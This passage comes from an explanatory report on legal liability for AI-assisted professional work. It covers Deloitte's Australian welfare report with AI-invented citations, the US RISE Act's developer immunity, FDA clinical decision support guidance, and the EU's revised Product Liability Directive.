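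The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, which does issue licences, took a similar view in a 2024 policy advisory. It described AI software as a tool that neither the state's engineering and surveying laws nor the board's own rules directly ban. Texas engineers must still follow the ordinary sealing rules, so they need to have directly supervised any work they seal, whichever tool produced it.

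### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This partly automated system penalises welfare recipients who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte was to check whether the system's code matched the law and the department's policies. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report was dated 4 July 2025.

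On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspicious references in Deloitte's report. The list came from a welfare academic, whom later coverage identified as Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney. The department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include the journalist's message. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to the message, cited it for a point about system design that had little to do with his argument.

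Five days later the newspaper asked about the report's use of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 court case about an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The report attributed a quotation to the judge and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order in the case. The order had no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in it. The report also misspelled the judge's name and three times gave the reference for an unrelated migration case.

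Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance released as *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Shortly before finishing the report, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format citations. Team members had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and the firm said their review had corrected some errors but missed others. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about these other uses.

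The errors in the citations were easy to find. The report had at least 138 footnotes, so spending two minutes on each would have taken less than five hours. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that a departmental official checked the footnotes and sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers on 1 July. This kind of check could not expose an invented book, because a citation of a printed book has no link to break. After the newspaper's questions, somebody went through the citations one by one and marked several "Unable to find".

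On 26 September Deloitte sent the department a corrected version. On its website, the department described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may well be true of the code analysis, but readers had good reason to wonder how carefully the team had checked the rest.

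### Why the firm bore the loss

Deloitte was working under a standard government contract for consultants. The template, the Department of Finance's *MAS Head Agreement* (2023), makes the firm the contracting party, requires it to use suitably qualified staff and holds it "fully responsible" for the services, even if it subcontracts them. The government could therefore hold the firm to account without finding out which employee had accepted a false citation.

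The payment schedule made the money easier to recover. In a letter of 8 September, the department told Deloitte that the final instalment had depended on a report that met professional quality standards. It asked for that instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22 percent of the fee. If the contract had promised the whole fee for any completed report, the department would probably have had to prove a breach and put a value on its loss. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) now recommends milestone payments as best practice.

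Critics thought the refund was too small. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) pointed out that it came to less than a quarter of the contract. The refund also didn't cover the time officials spent on the errors. But the department had kept the report and begun to act on its urgent findings, so it would have struggled to argue that the work was worthless.

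Deloitte's chief executive apologised in October, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte (2025) named no individual. In December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). If a supplier breaches the government's code of conduct, the government can exclude it from bidding, require it to fix the problem or cancel its contract.

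These powers can harm a firm more than a refund does. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes how officials suspended a research company, McNair yellowSquares, from the same supplier panel for just over a year. An independent report blamed an employee who had acted outside company policy. The employee lost their job, but the managing director also resigned, and the company had to improve its training and supervision before the suspension ended.

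### What a personal seal would have added

Deloitte's contract protected the client's money, but it gave the public little information about who was responsible. By December 2025 the partner in charge of the report was "retiring" from the firm, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), Media Dragon's repost of an Australian Financial Review story. Nobody had publicly named the partner. The head of the employment department believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but she didn't know how many.

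Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who lost the most had the most control. The partner may have allowed too little time for checking, or a junior consultant may have ignored clear instructions. A moral crumple zone can form inside a firm even when the firm takes the public blame, because the firm decides privately whom to punish. A licensing board investigating an engineer has to consider what the engineer knew and did, and the engineer can challenge its findings in court, as Gillum and Duncan did. The board can also act against someone who has already left the firm.

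A seal would also have given one person a reason to insist on a proper check before the report came out. Deloitte's schedule left one day for the department's final comments, one for corrections and one for delivery. A partner whose licence depended on responsible charge could have refused to release the report until somebody had opened every source. Responsible charge would also have required that partner to know that the team was using AI to complete the citations.

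A seal also identifies the version of a document that the signer approved. If the seal is electronic and secure, it shows whether anybody has changed the document since the engineer sealed it. This would have helped in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, where a government education plan contained AI-generated errors in 2025. The plan's authors said the errors had probably entered the text inside the government, after they had submitted their draft.

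A C$1.6 million healthcare report by Deloitte Canada in the province also contained fake citations. The accountants' professional body is investigating the firm, as Brake reports in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026). Bidders for the province's government contracts must now declare every intended use of AI. Under Australia's order forms for consultants, a firm whose client allows AI must now explain how it plans to use it. These declarations show the client where errors might come from, but they don't identify anyone who has checked the final text.

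A personal seal would be harder to apply to a consulting report than to a walkway design. The Deloitte review covered computer code, welfare law and public policy, and few people could competently direct work in all three. Engineers handle a similar problem by having the structural engineer seal the structural drawings and the electrical engineer seal the electrical ones. Consultants could divide a report in the same way, though somebody would still have to take responsibility for conclusions that draw on several parts.

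A seal could also create a moral crumple zone if the firm used it to escape liability. A partner with three days to seal a long report might sign without checking it, and the client might then be able to pursue only that partner. Missouri avoided this after the walkway collapse by disciplining G.C.E. International as well as its two engineers. A government that required consultants to seal their reports could likewise keep the firm fully responsible under the contract and withhold the final payment until the checks were complete.

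## The RISE Act: a bill to leave liability with the licensed professional

The Australian government could recover part of Deloitte's fee because it had a contract with the firm. A patient has no contract with the company whose AI system drafted her doctor's message, so she would have to sue that company for negligence or under product liability law. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a bill in the US Congress that would block most such lawsuits when a licensed professional used the system. The professional would stay liable under existing rules.

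Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and it has made no visible progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no later action. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A similar bill could easily follow, because several American rules already push liability towards the professional.

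### Which developers and errors the bill covers

The bill defines a developer to include anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or makes it available under their own name. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot under its own brand could therefore count as a developer. Morgan & Morgan apparently did this with the platform that generated the fake cases in Wadsworth. Clients could still sue such a firm for its lawyers' carelessness, but the firm might claim immunity for the tool's faults.

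The developer would be immune from civil liability for two kinds of error:

- The product gives false, misleading, fabricated or incomplete output in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm.
- The product fails to do something that it expressly or implicitly claims to be able to do.

The bill's use of "foresee" is surprising because a negligence claim normally succeeds only if the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The bill would therefore protect developers in the cases where they would otherwise be most likely to lose.

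The immunity would also apply to claims by people who aren't the professional's clients. Suppose an engineer uses an AI system to design a walkway for a hotel's owner, and the walkway collapses onto guests. The guests apparently couldn't sue the AI's developer. It seems the engineer couldn't either. A defendant who has paid for an injury can often ask a court to make others at fault contribute, but the bill contains no exception for such requests. The engineer could therefore have to pay for the developer's share of the harm as well as their own.

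Developers would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct, but not if they were merely careless. People could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or over uses outside professional work.

### What developers would have to publish

To qualify for the immunity, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The first is a model card, which describes in technical terms the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The second is a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters during training. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation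 of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode. Suppose it discovers on 1 March that its product confuses the names of two medicines. If a patient is harmed on 20 March, the developer is still immune unless it was reckless. If it misses the deadline and a patient is harmed on 10 April, the patient must also show that the missing update caused the harm, for instance because her doctor would have read the warning and checked the name.

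None of these conditions sets a minimum level of accuracy. A product that makes a serious error in one in ten documents could qualify if its developer published that figure. The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is a weak requirement if the peers' cards are lax. The bill doesn't require an independent audit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, leads policy at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft. According to VentureBeat (2025), he said the group tentatively endorsed the bill but worried that developers could keep their specifications secret by giving up the immunity, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might black out too much. His first concern is about transparency, but the signer is better off if a developer gives up its immunity, because the signer can still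 try to recover some of the loss from the developer.

### A professional who "exercises independent professional judgment"

The bill applies only when the user is a "learned professional", meaning someone who has specialised skill, holds a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". The last condition could describe doctors, lawyers and engineers in general, or it could require that the particular user exercised such judgment.

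If it is a general description, the developer is immune even when the sign-off was nominal. The arborist with two minutes per report would still fit it, because she has a licence and belongs to a profession whose members are supposed to think for themselves. She could be liable for missing a rotten tree, while the company whose system also missed it would owe nothing.

If it is a test of what the person did, the developer's immunity depends on the working conditions the deployer sets. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that nobody exercises independent judgment on 240 reports a day, so the developer is not immune. Developers would then have a reason to ask how their customers organise the review, and perhaps to refuse a customer with an absurd quota. Oddly, a developer could also be liable when the signer had checked nothing but immune when the signer had checked carefully and missed the error.

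In the Cigna case, Judge Drozd refused to treat a medical director's click as proof that she had made the decision. A court that applied the same reasoning to the RISE Act would look at what the signer actually did. But Drozd was interpreting a health plan and a California statute, so his ruling wouldn't bind a court reading this bill.

The bill probably doesn't cover some of the people in the earlier cases. A "client" has to engage the professional and rely on their judgment, but patients don't engage the medical director who denies their claims. Consultants like those at Deloitte usually hold no licence for the work, so a developer couldn't claim immunity for errors in their reports.

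### Lummis's case and the reply

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis argues that developers face legal risk "even when their tools are used responsibly" by trained professionals. She says that different standards in each state add to the uncertainty and discourage investment in AI for professional work. She also says the bill does not create blanket immunity, because developers must disclose enough for professionals to make informed decisions about which tools to use. Professionals keep their autonomy and remain "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

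This fairly describes how many professionals already work. Unlike a developer, the professional can examine the patient or ask the client a follow-up question, and in many settings is also free not to use the tool. The rule would work well in a case like Wadsworth, where the lawyers needed about 15 minutes to discover that the cases they had cited didn't exist.

This arrangement works much less well for people who can't detect the error. One of the bill's findings is that limited transparency makes it hard for professionals to assess when to use AI systems. Disclosure may help with that, but an average error rate doesn't show which draft is wrong. Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", under which liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He argues that building in features that help people understand a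 system costs a developer less than it would cost every user to make up for their absence.

Htin also objects to strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. He thinks it would discourage innovation and be a poor fit for a product that changes after its release. Lummis has a similar concern, but Htin's solution is negligence law with clearer duties. He favours protecting developers who follow a recognised risk-management standard, and cites a Texas law that does so. Under the RISE Act, a developer would only have to describe its risk management, and could be careless about a known problem without losing its immunity.

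Lummis's complaint about differing state laws supports a federal rule, but not specifically the RISE Act. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer accused of misusing or modifying a system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car, saying parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child.

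The toy car is a weak comparison for professional work, because no licensed expert stands between the toymaker and the child. But more recent federal proposals are also closer to Hawley's position. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Some state proposals go the other way. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of state legislation, quotes a Missouri bill that would make harm from an AI system the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI".

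### When the signer was careful and the developer is immune

Under the RISE Act, professionals would still owe only reasonable care. A patient harmed by an error would have no claim against a physician who took that care, and because the bill would also remove most claims against the developer, the patient would then bear the loss.

This is a realistic possibility because AI errors can be hard for users to foresee. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst treats this as a problem of foreseeability, an important part of negligence law. Berz cites his work in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) and adds examples: a system may have learned a coincidental pattern in its training data, or may reach its answer by a statistical process that nobody can follow. She doubts that clinicians can simply be expected to understand and question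 such recommendations.

Berz writes about English law, under which a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. A court can still reject that opinion as illogical. If a case like those in the message simulation really occurred, the physician could point to the many colleagues who miss such errors, and the patient could reply that those colleagues' way of reviewing drafts is illogical.

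She proposes moving part of the burden from individual clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse AI systems, while keeping clinicians responsible for their decisions. She distinguishes the information a hospital needs before it adopts a tool from the explanation a doctor needs with each result. She also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. The RISE Act deals only with general information about the product and wouldn't require an AI system to mark low-confidence drafts.

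Another proposal, *Operational Agency* (2026), would hold developers to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. It argues that a "reasonable AI developer" would understand how its models fail and act on its own systems' risk assessments. The paper compares these assessments to radio weather warnings. Once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for warnings even if most of the industry didn't. By the same reasoning, a developer whose logs show that its product confuses two medicines should fix it. The RISE Act would let the developer disclose the problem and delay the fix, unless doing so was reckless.

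### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts already let the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor knows the patient and is supposed to pass on what matters. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that a doctor who fails to do so may be liable under malpractice and informed consent law.

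They think the doctrine may also protect the developer of an AI system that gives advice to a doctor, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's records. It wouldn't help the developer of a chatbot that advises patients directly, because no doctor stands between them. The doctrine is also narrower than the RISE Act. It concerns failures to warn, so a patient could still argue that the system's design was defective.

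A doctor can act on a warning that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease by testing the patient's kidneys. A warning that an AI system sometimes invents facts applies equally to every answer, so the doctor can act on it only by checking them all. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis with generative AI, points out that the doctrine assumes the doctor is better placed to judge the risk. But when a language model produces fluent but invented evidence, the developer is better placed to detect the failure than a clinician in ordinary working conditions.

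That isn't true of every AI error. A doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin can spot a dangerous prescription that no developer could have caught. The doctrine makes sense where the doctor has this kind of extra knowledge, but fits poorly where the fault lies inside the system.

Physicians may also lose the option of declining to use AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite scholars who argue that, as the tools improve, failing to consult one could become malpractice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the resulting position, in which a person must by law use a system and is also legally responsible for its outcome. If the RISE Act also applied, that person couldn't share the loss with the developer. Berz, however, argues that a system's better statistics alone shouldn't oblige a doctor to use it.

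### Clinical software that escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016 federal law has exempted software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

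The exemption determines whether the product has to meet the FDA's device requirements, not who pays for an injury. But like the RISE Act, it is based on the assumption that a qualified human will check the output. It also gives developers a commercial reason to describe their products as aids for a clinician who makes the real decision, and they can repeat that description in court.

The FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), makes the exemption easier to use. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation seems more likely to produce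 a quick approval, because a list at least reminds the clinician that there is a choice.

The FDA's examples show how fine the distinctions are. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis can avoid enforcement if the radiologist reviews and finalises the report. If the software also analyses the scan to produce those findings, it remains a regulated device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack can also avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts one in the next 24 hours.

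According to the National Law Review, the FDA now discusses automation bias under the condition about independent review, along with the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation. Cooley complains that the FDA's only support for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 aviation article. That is thin support for a rule about medicine, but the more recent experiments in which physicians accepted planted errors make the concern hard to dismiss.

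Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that the software should give the clinician relevant information about the patient and show what is known and unknown. This is more useful than a general warning. However, the statutory condition depends on what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do, and a hospital can buy software that displays every source and then give its physicians one minute to read them.

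### Contract terms and insurance exclusions

A developer can also limit its liability through its contract with the buyer. The contract might disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, require the user to check everything, and cap the developer's liability at the fees paid in the past year. Suppose a small clinic pays $12,000 a year for an AI system with such a cap, and an error leads the clinic to pay a patient $500,000. Even if the developer caused the whole loss, the clinic could recover at most $12,000 under the contract. A large hospital group might negotiate a higher cap, but a doctor who practices alone probably couldn't.

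The patient never signed this contract, so she may still be able to sue the developer. Disclaimers don't always defeat claims by users either. Etkin and Joralemon report that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a defective-design claim, despite the company's terms of service. The parties settled before an appeals court ruled. The RISE Act would protect a complying developer much more than a contract can, because it would also apply to people who never agreed to one.

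Congress could also restrict these contracts. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft under which courts could not enforce terms that unreasonably limit liability. If the developer and the deployer both contributed to a harm, the injured person could recover the full amount from either.

Professionals usually carry malpractice insurance, which softens the effect of leaving liability with them. An AI exclusion in a policy removes this cover for claims involving AI. A broad exclusion, such as one for "any claim arising from the use of AI", might leave a lawyer without cover for her own bad argument if an AI system had formatted the citations, and she might not discover this until a client sued.

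*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen to date. But they are counting on developers' liability insurance and policies that cover businesses' own losses, which offers little reassurance to a physician whose malpractice policy excludes such losses. If she also couldn't sue the developer, she could lose her savings over a single error, and a patient with a large claim might not receive the full amount.

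### A hypothetical: 1,000 documents with 20 errors

The effect on incentives is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a firm uses an AI system to draft 1,000 documents, and 20 of them each contain an error that will cost $50,000, or $1 million in total if nobody does anything. Checking all the documents costs $300,000. A skilled signer catches 60 percent of the errors, which saves $600,000, while an unskilled one catches 10 percent, which saves $100,000. The developer could halve the number of errors for $200,000.

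| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unskilled signer checks | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Skilled signer checks | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer halves the errors | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer halves them and unskilled signer checks | $500,000 | $450,000 | $950,000 |
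| Developer halves them and skilled signer checks | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

A check is worth its cost only if the signer is skilled enough to catch more than 30 percent of the errors. Otherwise the firm would do better to skip it, and skipping it wouldn't be negligent under the Learned Hand formula. The physicians in the message simulation caught at most 35 percent of any of the planted errors, so they would barely meet that threshold. Once the developer had halved the errors, the signer would have to catch more than 60 percent of those left.

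With an unskilled signer, the cheapest solution by far is for the developer to improve the system. But if only the signer's side paid for errors, the improvement would cost the developer $200,000 and save it nothing in damages. If the developer had to pay half the cost of the errors, the improvement would save it $250,000, so it would have a reason to improve the system.

The case for the improvement gets stronger as more firms use the system, because the developer pays for it once while every firm pays for its own checks. With ten identical firms, the total would be $7 million if every firm used skilled checking, compared with $5.2 million if the developer halved the errors and nobody checked. The developer would then have a reason to act even if it bore only slightly more than 4 percent of the losses, so the signer could bear most of the liability without removing that incentive.

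These figures assume that every error costs the same and that the parties know the error rate. A real developer might have no affordable way to halve the errors, and liability would then raise its prices without making anyone safer.

### Can buyers tell which system is more accurate?

Defenders of the bill could reply that developers don't need the threat of lawsuits, because buyers will pay more for an accurate system. In the hypothetical, halving the errors is worth $500,000 to a firm with an unskilled signer, so it should be willing to pay the developer far more than the $200,000 the improvement costs. A firm that already pays for skilled checks would gain $200,000.

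But the firm with the most to gain is also the worst at noticing the difference. Suppose each firm tries both versions of the system on 1,000 documents. On average, the skilled signer would find 12 errors in the original and 6 in the improved version, while the unskilled signer would find 2 and 1. If the errors occur at random, the unskilled signer would find at least as many errors in the improved version about two times in five, compared with about one time in ten for the skilled signer. The firm with the unskilled signer could easily conclude that the improved version wasn't worth paying for.

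Buyers can judge an AI system's accuracy best when errors surface quickly and are easy to recognise. A law firm could check a few hundred citations drafted by an AI system, and a hospital group could test a diagnostic system on old cases with known outcomes. The RISE Act would make such evaluations easier because developers that wanted immunity would have to publish their test results and known failure modes. Without the bill, developers may have less reason to disclose them.

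Rare, delayed or ambiguous errors are much harder to count. If an AI system misses a patient's cancer, the patient may not find out for years, and even then nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software. Htin notes that failures may also stay hidden behind non-disclosure agreements or in a deployer's internal logs. A published accuracy figure may not hold for a clinic with different patients, and a new version of the product can make earlier tests out of date.

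The person who suffers from an inaccurate system also may not be the one who chooses it, since the deployer usually buys the software. The deployer has a reason to pay for accuracy if it has to compensate clients, but a much weaker one if a fine falls on the signer alone, as in Wadsworth, or if most injured people never claim. If clients claimed for only one error in five, halving the errors would save the firm $100,000 in damages, half of what the improvement costs. Unclaimed injuries weaken developer liability too, since people who don't sue the professional are unlikely to sue the developer.

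Insurers could help buyers that are too small to run their own tests. An insurer that covers thousands of physicians can see which systems lead to claims, and charge more to physicians who use the worse ones. Htin argues that premiums can work much like the Learned Hand formula, because a firm will adopt a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. This depends on insurers covering AI errors and recording which system produced them. If they exclude AI from their policies, they will have no such claims to learn from, and small practices will have to judge the software alone.

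## Moving liability off the signer: Europe's product liability directive and Utah's prescribing pilots

Under the RISE Act, a patient whose physician had been careful would usually have nobody to sue. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), takes nearly the opposite approach. It lets injured people claim compensation from the developer of a defective AI system without proving that anybody was careless. Utah is instead experimenting with removing the signer. It allows two companies to use AI to prescribe certain medicines, and after an initial period most of these prescriptions don't need a physician's approval.

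The EU's 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive from 1985. But an older AI system can count as a new product if it changes substantially, through an update or its own continued learning. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

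### Developers as manufacturers

The directive settles that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and that its developer counts as the manufacturer. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) explains to small Austrian businesses in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the developer's authorised representative or the company that imports the product.

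A company that sells somebody else's AI system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer, and a hospital that builds a system for its own staff can count as one too. A law firm that puts its own brand on a chatbot could therefore be liable in Europe, though it might gain immunity under the RISE Act. Merely using an AI system doesn't make someone a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who prepares letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes in them under the ordinary rules.

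The directive doesn't cover information as such. A publisher isn't liable under it for an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but the developer of a program that calculates the wrong dose probably is. An AI system that writes the wrong dose into a draft message resembles both. Courts will probably apply the directive to it, because the directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But a developer could argue that the information, rather than the software, harmed the patient, and no court has yet ruled on that argument under the new rules.

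### When an AI system counts as defective

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what an individual patient expects. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, who its users are, and whether it can keep learning after release. An older product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

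The directive doesn't specify how often an AI system may be wrong. For example, it leaves open whether a diagnostic system that misses one cancer in 50 is good enough, even though such a system might be safer than most physicians.

Under the European Union's directive, a developer can't escape liability simply by publishing a list of known faults. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the RISE Act, by contrast, publishing known faults is one of the conditions for immunity.

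The recitals also count some user mistakes, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, as foreseeable use. A patient's lawyer could extend this to a physician who reads less closely after 40 sound drafts in a row. The developer would answer that it sold the system as an aid for professionals who check every draft, so nobody was entitled to expect the drafts to be safe on their own. The patient could then cite the message simulation. If most physicians miss such errors, it is hard to argue that their review makes the product safe.

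For AI, a developer's most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer knew. This defence would hardly work for invented facts, a well-known fault of language models, but it might work for a flaw that no published test could have revealed. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland's draft law leaves this defence out, while Germany and several other states keep it.

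### Which losses qualify

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The table applies these limits to situations like those in earlier sections, assuming that each happened in the EU and that a defective AI system contributed to it.

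| Person affected | Loss | Could the directive help? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who follows a wrong AI-drafted message and falls seriously ill | Injury | Yes |
| Hotel guests under a walkway that an engineer designed with AI | Death or injury | Yes |
| Cyclist hit by a branch after an AI system passed the tree as sound | Injury | Yes |
| Client whose lawyer cites invented cases | Money, or a lost argument | No |
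| Patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a blood test | An unpaid bill | No |
| Government that buys a report with false references | Money | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, saying they must pay for harm to people but not for money that an agent loses. A client who receives a bad brief must still rely on ordinary claims for negligence or breach of contract, usually against the lawyer or the firm. The directive therefore gives lawyers and consultants little relief and does not give their clients a new source of compensation.

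Where the directive applies, a developer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, though a cap in its contract with a clinic might still bind the clinic.

### How a patient could prove a defect

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with an AI system, because the developer holds the test results and sometimes can't explain a particular output either. Suppose an AI draft mistakes a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, the physician sends it, and the child suffers lasting harm. A claim against the developer might run like this:

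1. The parents show that their claim is plausible, perhaps with the messages and the hospital's records. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on similar cases, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the system was defective. It does the same if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
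3. If the developer discloses its evidence but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect was likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The parents must also connect the defect with the injury. The court presumes this link if the harm is typical of such a defect, or if the link is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the child was already beyond help when the parents wrote. The parents don't have to explain how the AI system works, or how its workings make their case hard to prove. EU member states are implementing the presumptions unevenly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make them easier to trigger, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive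 permits this.

### The physician can still be sued

The directive still doesn't shield the person who signed. The parents keep any negligence claim they have against the physician or the clinic, and can choose whom to sue. The developer will often be the more attractive defendant, because the parents don't have to prove it was careless.

The physician's mistake also doesn't reduce the developer's liability. Suppose the child's losses are €1 million, and a court thinks the physician was 60 percent responsible and the developer 40 percent. The parents can still recover the full €1 million from the developer, which may then be able to recover part of it from the physician or the clinic, depending on national law. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33 percent of the compensation.

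So a careless physician may still pay in the end. The rule makes more difference when the physician took reasonable care and the system was defective, because the developer then bears the loss. It could also mean that fewer physicians are sued. It does not protect physicians from dismissal or the loss of a licence, which may matter more to them than damages that an employer or insurer would pay.

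### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and late national laws

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue a developer or deployer for negligence. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume in some cases that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Depending on national law, these lawsuits could have included claims for financial loss. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

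In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But product liability law already covers a charger that burns someone. The withdrawn directive would have mattered more to people whose losses that law excludes, such as the client with the bad brief.

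Most states were also late in adopting the directive that survived. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had a draft, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that there was still no government bill in parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private developer and has to use the existing national law.

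American proposals from late 2026, including Trahan's draft, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### Prescriptions without a signer in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a rule for a particular AI product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. It has used this power for prescribing, which American law has long reserved for licensed professionals.

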